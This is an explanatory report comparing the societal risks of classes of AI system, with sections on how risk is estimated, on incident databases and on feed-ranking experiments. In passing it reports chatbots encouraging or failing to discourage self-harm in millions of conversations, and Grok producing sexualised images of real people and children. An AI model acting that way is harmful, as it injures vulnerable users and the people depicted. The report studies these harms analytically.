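# Which kinds of AI system carry the greatest risk to society, and why language models get so much of the attention

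## What kinds of AI system are there, and how can their risks be compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does things people once associated only with human intelligence. It includes feeds that billions of people scroll through, scores that welfare offices use to decide whose claims to check, drones that pick out their own targets, and chatbots that answer questions. These systems work and hurt people in different ways, and it is not obvious which should worry society most.

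Part of the difficulty is that "AI" can mean different things. In *Are large language models worth it?*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) calls AI a marketing term and tells readers to take it to mean "large language model" whenever he uses it. He works at Anthropic, which sells such models, and was speaking at a conference about them, so this did little harm there, but as a general habit it leaves out most of the field. According to the Australian government's guidance page *Risks and harms*, most AI systems now in use are narrow, meaning that each does one specific task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives ranking search results and playing chess as examples of narrow AI, and contrasts it with general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks.

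The AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, defines AI systems broadly. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Those four outputs point to four rather different kinds of machine. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, made the same point in 2022 by comparing virtual assistants, self-driving vehicles and video recommendations for children, whose risks have little in common. Its framework describes any system along five dimensions: the people and planet it affects, its economic context, its data, its model, and its task and output.

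### Seven classes

AI systems fall into seven classes, based mainly on what they output and who or what acts on it. Most of them now rely on machine learning. Engineers choose an objective instead of writing out all the rules, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

Recommender systems choose and order what each user sees on social networks, video sites and online shops. They take a record of what a person has clicked, watched and skipped, together with a pool of posts, videos or products, and produce a ranked list. Engineers usually train the system to predict what the person will do with each item, so that the items the person is most likely to click or keep watching come near the top.

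A scoring system predicts something about a person, or identifies them, so that an institution can decide how to treat them. The input may be an income history, a criminal record or a photograph of a face, and the output is a number, a category or a name. Banks, courts, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use these systems. Designers have to choose what the system should predict, and they can choose badly. *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (Stanford study panel AI100, 2021) describes a program from the health company Optum that was meant to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers had it consider each patient's future cost, which turned out to be a poor measure of need.

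Control systems act directly and continuously on a machine, a market or a network. They take in sensor readings or prices and produce a steering angle, a valve setting or a trade, in some cases many times a second. Their objective might be to keep a car in its lane or an electricity grid in balance. Carmakers, utilities and trading firms run them. Narrow optimisers such as pricing software also belong in this category. A landlord or an airline enters demand and rivals' prices, and the program sets the price it calculates will earn the most.

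An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone switches it on. Armed forces operate these weapons, which compare camera images, radar returns or heat signatures with a target profile set by their makers or operators, and attack when they find a match. A drone that a pilot steers by video until it hits is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is software that proposes targets to an officer, though both may use a lot of AI.

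Biological design tools are models trained on biological data to predict known structures or the missing parts of natural sequences. A scientist might enter a protein's sequence and get back its predicted shape, or enter a desired property and get back a new sequence. University laboratories and drug companies are the main users.

Image and video generators take a written description, often with a photograph, and return a picture or a clip. Developers train them on very large numbers of images so that the output fits the description and looks real. Companies offer them as online services, and people can run some at home. Their best-known harmful output is the deepfake, which shows people saying or doing things they never said or did.

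Language models take in text, and now usually images and sound, and produce text piece by piece. Developers train them to predict the next piece of a huge body of writing, then train them further to answer questions, reason and use tools. An agent is usually a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back in as new input until the task is finished, without a person approving each step. A handful of companies run the most capable models, and many businesses build products on them. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

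These classes overlap. A single attack drone can combine an image classifier with a control system, and it is also an autonomous weapon if nobody approves the shot. Bengio and colleagues count image generators, video generators, robot controllers and even protein models as general-purpose AI. They include protein models because a model trained to predict a protein's structure can also help to predict how proteins interact, or to design small new ones. Those tasks are all within biology, a much narrower range than that of a system that writes both contracts and computer code, so it makes more sense to treat biological design tools as a separate class.

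Overlap between the classes also affects how harms are counted. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, and the ranking is unfair. Counting the harm under language models makes that class look more dangerous than counting it under scoring systems would. It is tidier to count each harm under the function that caused it and note the type of model underneath, but this gets harder as companies build more of the other classes out of language models.

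Some harmful automation involves no machine learning at all. AI100 warned that systems that automate social services can become rigid and shut out migrants and others who are easily missed, and hand-written rules are enough to cause this. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients using simple arithmetic that spread their annual income evenly over the year. A program that only applies rules programmers wrote out in full arguably infers nothing, so it may fall outside the European definition of AI even if it harms many people.

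### What risk consists of

EU lawmakers define risk in Article 3 as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and Bengio and colleagues use almost the same words. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply. For a system that could cause several different harms, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on and sizes h₁, h₂ and so on, the expected harm is

p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

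A one in ten chance of losing $1 million thus counts the same as a certain loss of $100,000. Two kinds of risk are hard to calculate this way. Tail risk comes from very unlikely events that would do very great harm, and their probability, p, is tiny and has never been measured. Diffuse harm is a small harm to each of very many people. It is hard to trace to any single event, and nobody can measure its size, h, well.

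Several features of a system raise or lower p or h, and the classes differ on all of them. *Article 7* of the EU's AI Act lists features that the Commission must consider when judging whether a new use of AI belongs on the Act's list of high-risk uses. They include how widely people use the system, how far it acts without a human who can override it, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. The Commission must also consider whether those affected can opt out, and how weak their position is relative to whoever runs the system. On the last two points, a score given to benefit claimants looks worse than a social media feed, because a user can delete the app, at least in principle, while a claimant has no other welfare office to go to. Article 7 omits speed, breadth of capability and ease of misuse, perhaps because lawmakers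 had in mind systems with one intended purpose.

Feeds and chatbots reach far more people than other kinds of AI system. Bengio and colleagues put the number of general-purpose AI users at almost a billion in early 2026, and it has grown since. A scoring system normally covers only one institution's claimants, borrowers or defendants.

A system's autonomy depends partly on how people use it. Annotators for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, sort reported incidents into three levels of autonomy, which appear in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. At level 1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, a person watches and can override it in real time. At level 3, the system only makes a suggestion, which a person chooses to follow. A feed is at level 1 because nobody checks each list before it appears.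 A risk score in a courtroom is formally at level 3, but AI100 raised the concern that courts would mistake a probability for a fact. If a judge always follows the score, the system operates close to level 1, even though the software hasn't changed.

A system with a broader range of uses can go wrong in more ways. Pricing software can do little harm beyond setting bad prices. A model that writes working code can also help write malware, and its developers cannot foresee every situation in which people will use it, let alone test them all.

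People can intervene more easily when a system acts slowly and its effects can be reversed. Trading software can place thousands of orders before a supervisor can react, while a wrong benefit decision may take weeks to take effect and can still be overturned on appeal. A shop can easily correct an overcharge with a refund, unlike an error that causes a death. Article 7 bars the Commission from treating damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Releasing a model can also be irreversible, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall one once they have published its weights.

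Some harms are also easier to see than others. When a driverless car hits someone, there is a wreck, a victim and probably a news story, but someone filtered out by a hiring program may never learn that the program existed. CSET's definition of AI harm requires an entity that experienced a harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A feed that makes millions of teenagers slightly more anxious could easily fail this test even if the effect is real, which is one reason to treat incident counts with care.

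Ease of misuse depends on how much the user already has to know. A biological design tool is of little use to someone who doesn't know which protein to ask about, whereas a language model takes questions in plain words. Carlini has heard that a specialist in biology could probably already make a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and he thinks society relies on people with that training having also learned why they should not. A model that supplied the skill to anyone would put it in reach of people who had never learned why they should not use it.

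### One system, a whole class, and what was there before

The question "How dangerous are recommender systems?" can be about a typical one, the worst one, or all of them together, and the answers can differ widely. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions and customer-service chatbots alongside spam filters as uses that present no particular risk. Product suggestions come from recommender systems, and customer-service chatbots are now usually language models. Both uses are probably harmless, but we can't infer much from that about the largest video feed or the most capable agent. The risk of a single technique also depends on how it is used. Facial recognition works well for unlocking a phone, as the OECD notes, but can infringe human rights in other uses.

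The total risk from a class of AI system depends on how its systems are spread across operators. Thousands of institutions run their own scoring systems, so each system does limited damage, the errors differ from place to place, and the total is the sum of many modest harms. Only a few companies run the feeds and the leading language models, so each system accounts for a large part of its class's risk, and one flaw can appear everywhere at once.

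Total risk also differs from added, or marginal, risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Researchers try to measure added risk with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with, for example, only an internet connection. Forgers doctored photographs long before image generators existed, so a generator's added risk comes from the extra fakes and the lower cost of making them. Added risk is the right quantity for deciding whether to release a particular model, but the total for the class seems closer to what people want to know when they ask which part of AI does society most damage.

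If developers' only baseline for each new model is the last one on the market, each release may look nearly harmless even as the total risk rises. Ten releases in a row that each raise the risk by 5% leave it 63% higher than at the start.

### An invented example

Two made-up systems show how these parts combine. The unit is the healthy year, one year of life in full health, so illness and death can be added together.

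System A is something like a feed. A billion people use it, and each loses 0.0001 healthy years to it every year, or about 53 minutes, for a total of 100,000 healthy years per year. System B does no harm in almost every year, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people, who would lose 40 healthy years each. That would be a loss of 400 million healthy years, and multiplying by the probability gives an expected loss of 40,000 per year. On these numbers, A is two and a half times as bad as B.

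If B's yearly probability is instead 1 in 1,000, its expected harm rises to 400,000 lost healthy years, four times that of A. B ranks as worse than A whenever its probability is above 1 in 4,000. The ranking can also flip for other reasons. For example, if three quarters of the harm from A would have happened without it, because people would have spent the time on some equally unhealthy pastime, then A adds only 25,000 lost healthy years, which is less than even the original estimate for B.

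| Assumption | System A: expected healthy years lost per year | System B: expected healthy years lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| As first stated | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| B's yearly probability is 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Three quarters of A's harm would have happened anyway | 25,000 | 40,000 |

Experience helps very little in choosing between the two probabilities for B. The system has a 99.9% chance of running for ten years without incident if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and a 99.0% chance if it is 1 in 1,000. It would take roughly 3,000 years without incident to make the higher risk look implausible. The estimate for A is easier to study, but a small error in it could change the comparison. If the true loss is 21 minutes per person a year rather than 53, A and the original B come out level, and a difference of half an hour a year in someone's health is hard to detect.

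Real estimates disagree by more than the factor of ten in this example. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as now. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. Much of that gap comes from different definitions, since one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Some of it may come from who answered. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their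 peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good generalist forecasters do. In their estimates of severity, the experts on the panel also disagreed with each other most about the chance of catastrophe.

The study ranks types of risk, which do not correspond to classes of system. Its category of weapons and cyberattacks, for example, includes both autonomous weapons and malware that a language model helped to write. But the study does show how much a ranking depends on the scale. The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The mean severity was almost the same for false information (3.44) and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapon design (3.49), yet the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Averaging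 the levels gives little weight to small chances of extreme harm. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bottom level to the top raises the mean by just 0.04, but a one per cent chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, while a certain "substantial" harm meant fewer than 100 casualties. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change, which would make diffuse harms rank too low.

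People would still disagree about values even if the numbers were exact. System A's loss of 100,000 healthy years equals 2,500 people losing 40 years each. Someone who thinks a healthy year counts equally whoever loses it will treat the two as equally bad. Others deny that a billion trivial losses can be as bad as a few thousand deaths. Their case is considerably weaker if the 53 minutes is only an average, and most users lose nothing while a small minority become seriously ill. There is also a good argument for giving B more weight than its expected harm, because ten million deaths at once would damage the hospitals, governments and economies that the survivors depend on, and the figure of 40 years per victim leaves that damage out. However, A's harm is happening now, while B's probability is a guess, and someone who is anxious or has a stake in the answer can raise it tenfold without anyone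 being able to prove them wrong.

Carlini compares the two camps to protesters outside a coal plant. People who live beside it complain about soot, people who live far away warn about the climate, and he thinks both are right. He thinks the attention the distant risk deserves depends on how good language models will become. He would advise researchers to leave the speculative dangers alone if he knew that progress was about to stop, and would advise the opposite if he knew that models would match people at every task within two years. In November 2025 he found both futures plausible. Progress has shown no sign of levelling off in the year since then, which makes the second future more likely but doesn't settle what probability to enter for a system like B.

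## What do records of past harm show about each kind of system?

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, is one of the best-known public records of harm from AI. Its *About* page gives three examples of what belongs there: a driverless car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. Anyone can submit a report, most often a news article. Editors either attach it to an existing incident or open a new entry, so twenty articles about one crash count as one incident. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had passed 1,800. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, had sent in 3,336 of the 5,866 submissions it counted.

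The database mixes all kinds of AI together, which makes patterns hard to see. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, and his colleagues built the MIT AI Incident Tracker to sort the entries. A language model reads the reports for each incident and labels the type of risk, whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, how severe it was, and which risk level of the EU's AI Act would apply. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents.

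The labels for cause look fairly dependable, and those for severity much less so. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts and eight language models labelled the same ten incidents. On severity, the two experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Every model did well on cause, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the experts after the researchers rewrote its instructions, but they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them.

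### The shift to deepfakes

Before 2023, reports in the database most often cited systems such as driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) in TIME magazine. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now attributes around half of all reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video.

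Most of these systems did what their users wanted. In the newest version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes about half of all incidents as intentional, and that share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Malicious actors are the largest of its seven risk categories. The newest version gives no percentage for this category, but an older version, *Risk Classification Overview*, put it at 35% of all incidents and 57% of those reported in 2025. Of the 426 incidents in that category, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

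In the tracker's newest version, about 26% of the 1,600 incidents would count as high-risk under the AI Act, and another 5% involve uses that the Act prohibits. In the older version, 35% were high-risk. If 426 incidents were 35% of that version's total, it held about 1,200 incidents, of which about 420 were high-risk. The newest version also has about 420, so the tracker gained roughly 400 incidents but hardly any high-risk ones. That could be because deepfake scams are not on the Act's high-risk list. The tracker's makers had also planned to relabel every incident with a new model and new instructions, which may explain part of the drop in the high-risk share.

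Atherton (2026) gives a finer breakdown in *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly series that sorts new entries by theme. The table shows totals of his figures for the 257 entries from February to July 2026, with each theme roughly matched to a class of system.

| Theme | Entries | Class most often involved |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 49 | Image, video and voice generators |
| Political influence and misinformation | 41 | Image, video and voice generators |
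| Errors in courts, journalism and official documents | 29 | Language models |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 25 | Control systems |
| Privacy, likeness and reputation | 24 | Image, video and voice generators |
| Sexual images | 23 | Image, video and voice generators |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 23 | Language models |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 20 | Language models |
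| Policing and other institutional decisions | 15 | Scoring systems |
| Gambling, pricing, hiring and layoffs | 8 | Scoring systems and pricing software |

On this rough matching, image, video and voice generators account for 53% of the entries, language models for 28%, control systems for 10%, and scoring and pricing systems for 9%. Atherton has no group for feeds.

### Fraud, sexual images and Grok

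Most of the fraud follows a pattern that Atherton described in February 2026. A fake video shows a politician, a television presenter or a business leader recommending an investment. A social network shows the video to its users, and those who click reach a site that takes their money. One campaign in Sweden allegedly took 500 million kronor from 5,000 investors. Other fakes advertise medical products. In one case in the AI Incident Database, someone altered a real recording of a Slovenian surgeon so that he seemed to endorse a remedy for parasites.

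Nobody knows how much of this fraud depends on AI. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of them, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues, who collected these figures, think AI probably played a part in more than those 4,400. But even when a complaint mentions AI, the victim might have lost the money without it, because swindlers made up celebrity endorsements long before they could fake videos.

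Sexual deepfakes often start from an ordinary photograph of someone the user knows. Many of the recorded cases come from schools. In one case in Zacatecas, Mexico, someone reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors.

The best-known episode involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. After an update in late December 2025, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short instruction, and it would produce a fake image of that person undressed. The service was free and almost instant, and Grok published the images in its replies on X. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images that sexualised children. Grok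 is mainly a language model, but its image generator did the harm, so the episode belongs under image generators.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation. xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing. This did not end the problem, judging by IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026). In September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation. An EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban or should instead have enforced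 the Digital Services Act, which already requires large platforms to address such risks.

### Entries and harm

The AI Incident Database records the main wave of Grok images as a single entry, Incident 1329, with a few related entries for particular victims. It also has one entry each for a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan in November 2026, injuring nobody, and a Taiwanese romance scam whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many victims each entry represents. For deepfake investment scams in the United States in 2025, they found 21 entries and estimated between 23 and 970,166 victims.

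The number of entries also depends on who looks for incidents. While following Kosovo's election in 2026, Atherton noticed reports of fake videos and searched back through the local press. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries he added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. He also told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

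The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories by machine, so it doesn't depend on one editor's interests. In September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, but many are duplicates or general articles. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed the repeats and trend pieces, only three separate cases remained.

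Most harm never becomes a database entry. Someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was responsible, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. A contributor then has to find the report, and an editor has to accept it. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as six filters whose biases multiply. If 80% of cases pass each filter, 26% end up in the database, but if only half pass each one, fewer than 2% do. A fatal crash involving a driverless car passes easily. They also describe a case that would never reach the database, in which a credit score used somewhere outside the English-speaking world penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

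Incident records also miss harms that happen in private. Using figures published by OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for that year. Not every bad reply leads to an injury, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but the gap is far too large for either caveat to explain. The trend in the entries was also misleading. They rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated share of conversations about suicide or self-harm in which the chatbot responded badly fell from 60% to about a third. The total number of bad conversations still grew because many more people were talking to chatbots about these subjects.

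Diffuse harm is almost absent from the records. An older version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, listed no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. The advertising system behind Facebook and Instagram shows how diffuse harm from recommender systems goes unrecorded. It chooses which ads each user sees, much as a feed chooses posts. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported preliminary findings that scammers' ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU and that Meta, which owns both networks, had not done enough to protect users. Some of the ads used AI to impersonate public figures. Meta can still contest the findings.

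The AI Incident Database has one entry, Incident 1268, for the role of Meta's ad and targeting systems in fraud. In the same three-month batch, Atherton points to 15 entries for scams that impersonated particular people, from Thai news presenters to Elon Musk, and at least three of those scams ran on Facebook. Each scam used a famous person's likeness and had its own local news story, while the system that spread such ads across a continent had only one story, about Meta's revenue from fraud.

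A feed's subtler effects might produce no entries at all, while a few scammers with a video generator could produce several in a week. In the hypothetical example, System A slightly harmed the health of its billion users, but that harm has no date, and no user could show that they were a victim. A journalist would have nothing to report until someone leaked a study or filed a lawsuit, as has happened with real social media companies.

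Secrecy keeps some harm from other systems out of the records. Armed forces rarely explain what their software did in an attack, so a case enters the database only if outsiders find out. The title of one entry from 2026, about a US strike on an Iranian primary school, describes a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system as "reportedly" involved. Companies also keep secrets, and the EU and California laws that require some of them to report serious incidents to the authorities don't require them to tell the public.

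Incident counts therefore can't rank the classes by the harm they do. Image and video generators have the highest counts and feeds are near the bottom, but much of that gap probably comes from how easily a deepfake becomes a news story. The counts can't measure tail risk either, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no entries. They can prove that a kind of harm occurs and, where the reports are accurate, set a minimum for its size. They can also help show whether one kind of harm is getting worse, if researchers know how much people use the system and reporting habits stay the same. Mengesha and colleagues estimated such a trend for chatbots and for driverless cars, using figures from companies and regulators. For wrongful arrests after facial recognition, AI-aided cyberattacks on banks and deepfake investment scams, they concluded that there was too little public evidence to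 estimate a trend.

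## How much harm do recommender systems do?

Feeds rarely appear in incident databases, so the evidence on them comes from other sources. Researchers have run experiments that change what people see, and in 2026 American juries began to decide whether social media had harmed children. Knowing how a feed chooses its posts helps in weighing both kinds of evidence.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the recommender system first gathers candidates, perhaps a thousand or so posts out of the millions available. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and the system picks those because people with similar habits engaged with them. A trained model then estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability, p, by a weight, w, which reflects how much the company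 values that action, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Filters remove repeated posts and posts from blocked accounts, and the remaining posts with the highest scores go to the top. The company records what the user does next, and engineers retrain the model on those records, so clicks affect what later feeds show.

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes it as an ordinary system for predicting engagement, much like those of other large platforms. The company withheld the trained models and the data behind them but published a set of weights. A like counted 0.5, a retweet (sharing the post with one's own followers) 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's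 Leadership*. The largest weight listed in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* is 75, for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Some accounts give a higher figure for replies because Twitter changed it after the release. In the first version, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

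Suppose the system has to rank a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's rant about politics for one user. The weights in the table are Twitter's from 2023, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Rant: probability | Rant: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 4% | 0.540 |
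| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.04% | 0.030 | 0.4% | 0.300 |
| Score | | | 0.204 | | 0.885 |

The rant scores more than four times as high, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. A high weight on replies was enough to cause this, even if nobody at Twitter wanted arguments, because an angry reply earns as many points as a friendly one. The real formula had other terms, including penalties for posts that people report or ask to see less of, which would lower the scores of some rants.

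X has since replaced this system. The code it released on 20 January 2026 uses a design taken from xAI's language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. xAI's *X algorithm* describes a May 2026 version that still uses the same basic method: it gathers posts from followed accounts and from strangers, predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and takes a weighted sum of the predictions. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, finds the newer code less transparent than it first appears, because a trained model now controls the selection and outsiders can learn less by reading the rules.

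### The case for treating feeds as a leading risk

People who count feeds among the most dangerous kinds of AI usually start with their reach. Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* reports that users spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017 and about as long on YouTube in 2019. The paper was written for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Adding Netflix and rounding up, Vendrov and Nixon arrived at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human life every year. They guessed that this time would be 1% better if the systems served users' interests. On that guess, users lose a million healthy years annually, ten times the figure for the invented System A.

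The 1% is only a guess, and Vendrov and Nixon could easily imagine the true total being a hundred times larger or smaller, anywhere from 10,000 to 100 million healthy years. Their estimate compares today's feeds with better feeds rather than with no feeds at all, so someone could lose 1% in this sense and still be glad that the app exists.

Their main complaint is about what companies train feeds to do. Clicks and time spent are easy to count but only loosely match what users care about. Companies still have a good reason to use these measures, because they sell users' attention to advertisers. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute concludes that feeds serve advertisers first and users second.

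Two studies provide direct evidence of this mismatch between what feeds show and what users prefer. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant and the ten latest from accounts the participant followed, then asked about them in random order. The algorithm's political tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and participants did not prefer them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined X's later "For you" feed, which treats outrage as a sign of interest, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). X also showed more ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response, to self-described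 Democrats, though 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) notes that the reason is unclear.

Retraining can make the mismatch worse. Engineers train each new model on clicks on posts that an older model chose, so the data contain nothing about posts the older model never showed. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, criticise their own field for treating behaviour as truth. Researchers usually judge a recommender by how well it predicts what users found in the past, which cannot show whether they would have been happier with something else. People who write posts are also part of the loop, because anyone who notices that angry posts do well has a reason to write more of them.

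Vendrov and Nixon's strongest argument for working on feeds concerns a bigger problem than the harm feeds do. They expected the work to help keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can, in line with human wishes. In both cases, engineers have to learn what people want from limited feedback and make a system that hostile users cannot manipulate. Feeds also have so many users that a bad idea would fail quickly and visibly. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that probably fewer than 100 people worldwide were doing this work, and thought that a new research field of 10 to 30 people could make better feeds arrive about three years sooner.

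They took their figure for the danger from AGI, 3 billion healthy years lost per year, from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. It is 3,000 times their figure for feeds. Both numbers are very rough, but anyone who accepts them has a reason to work on feeds, though not to call them the most dangerous kind of AI.

Critics questioned the evidence of harm. Vendrov and Nixon's essay had blamed feeds for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation, but in 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative". The critics argued that nobody can be confident a change will help unless someone can identify a definite problem. A feed trained on people's considered judgements might cut out harmless fun, and one that took requests in plain words might help people collect proof that their opponents are awful. Critics also thought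 that anyone worried about AGI should work on AGI directly. Vendrov and Nixon answered that some changes, such as letting outside researchers examine the systems, would do good even if feeds turned out to be mostly harmless. They had also warned that a system that can reduce anger can also increase it, and that people whose feeds served them well might start to trust AI in general more than it deserved.

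### What happens when researchers change the feed

The best-known experiment on feeds took place during the 2020 US election. For three months, academics working with Meta gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent less time in the apps and saw a rather different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation.

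Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this experiment could have missed an effect. The experiment tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed after years of using it. If ranking had already influenced whom they followed, they would still see many of the same accounts after leaving.

To find out, they ran an experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. They paid 4,965 active American users to stick to either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested switching in both directions. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their original feed.

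| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Users' party loyalties did not change in either direction. Neither did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

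Whom people follow seems to explain the difference. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked feed, while the share from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. Ranking also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Some people new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds even if they later switched ranking off.

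The result is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. Only about 1,200 of the participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. They were slightly older than the others and more likely to have degrees. Correcting for such differences did not change the findings, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, and the experiment covered only one platform, whose owner had strong political views.

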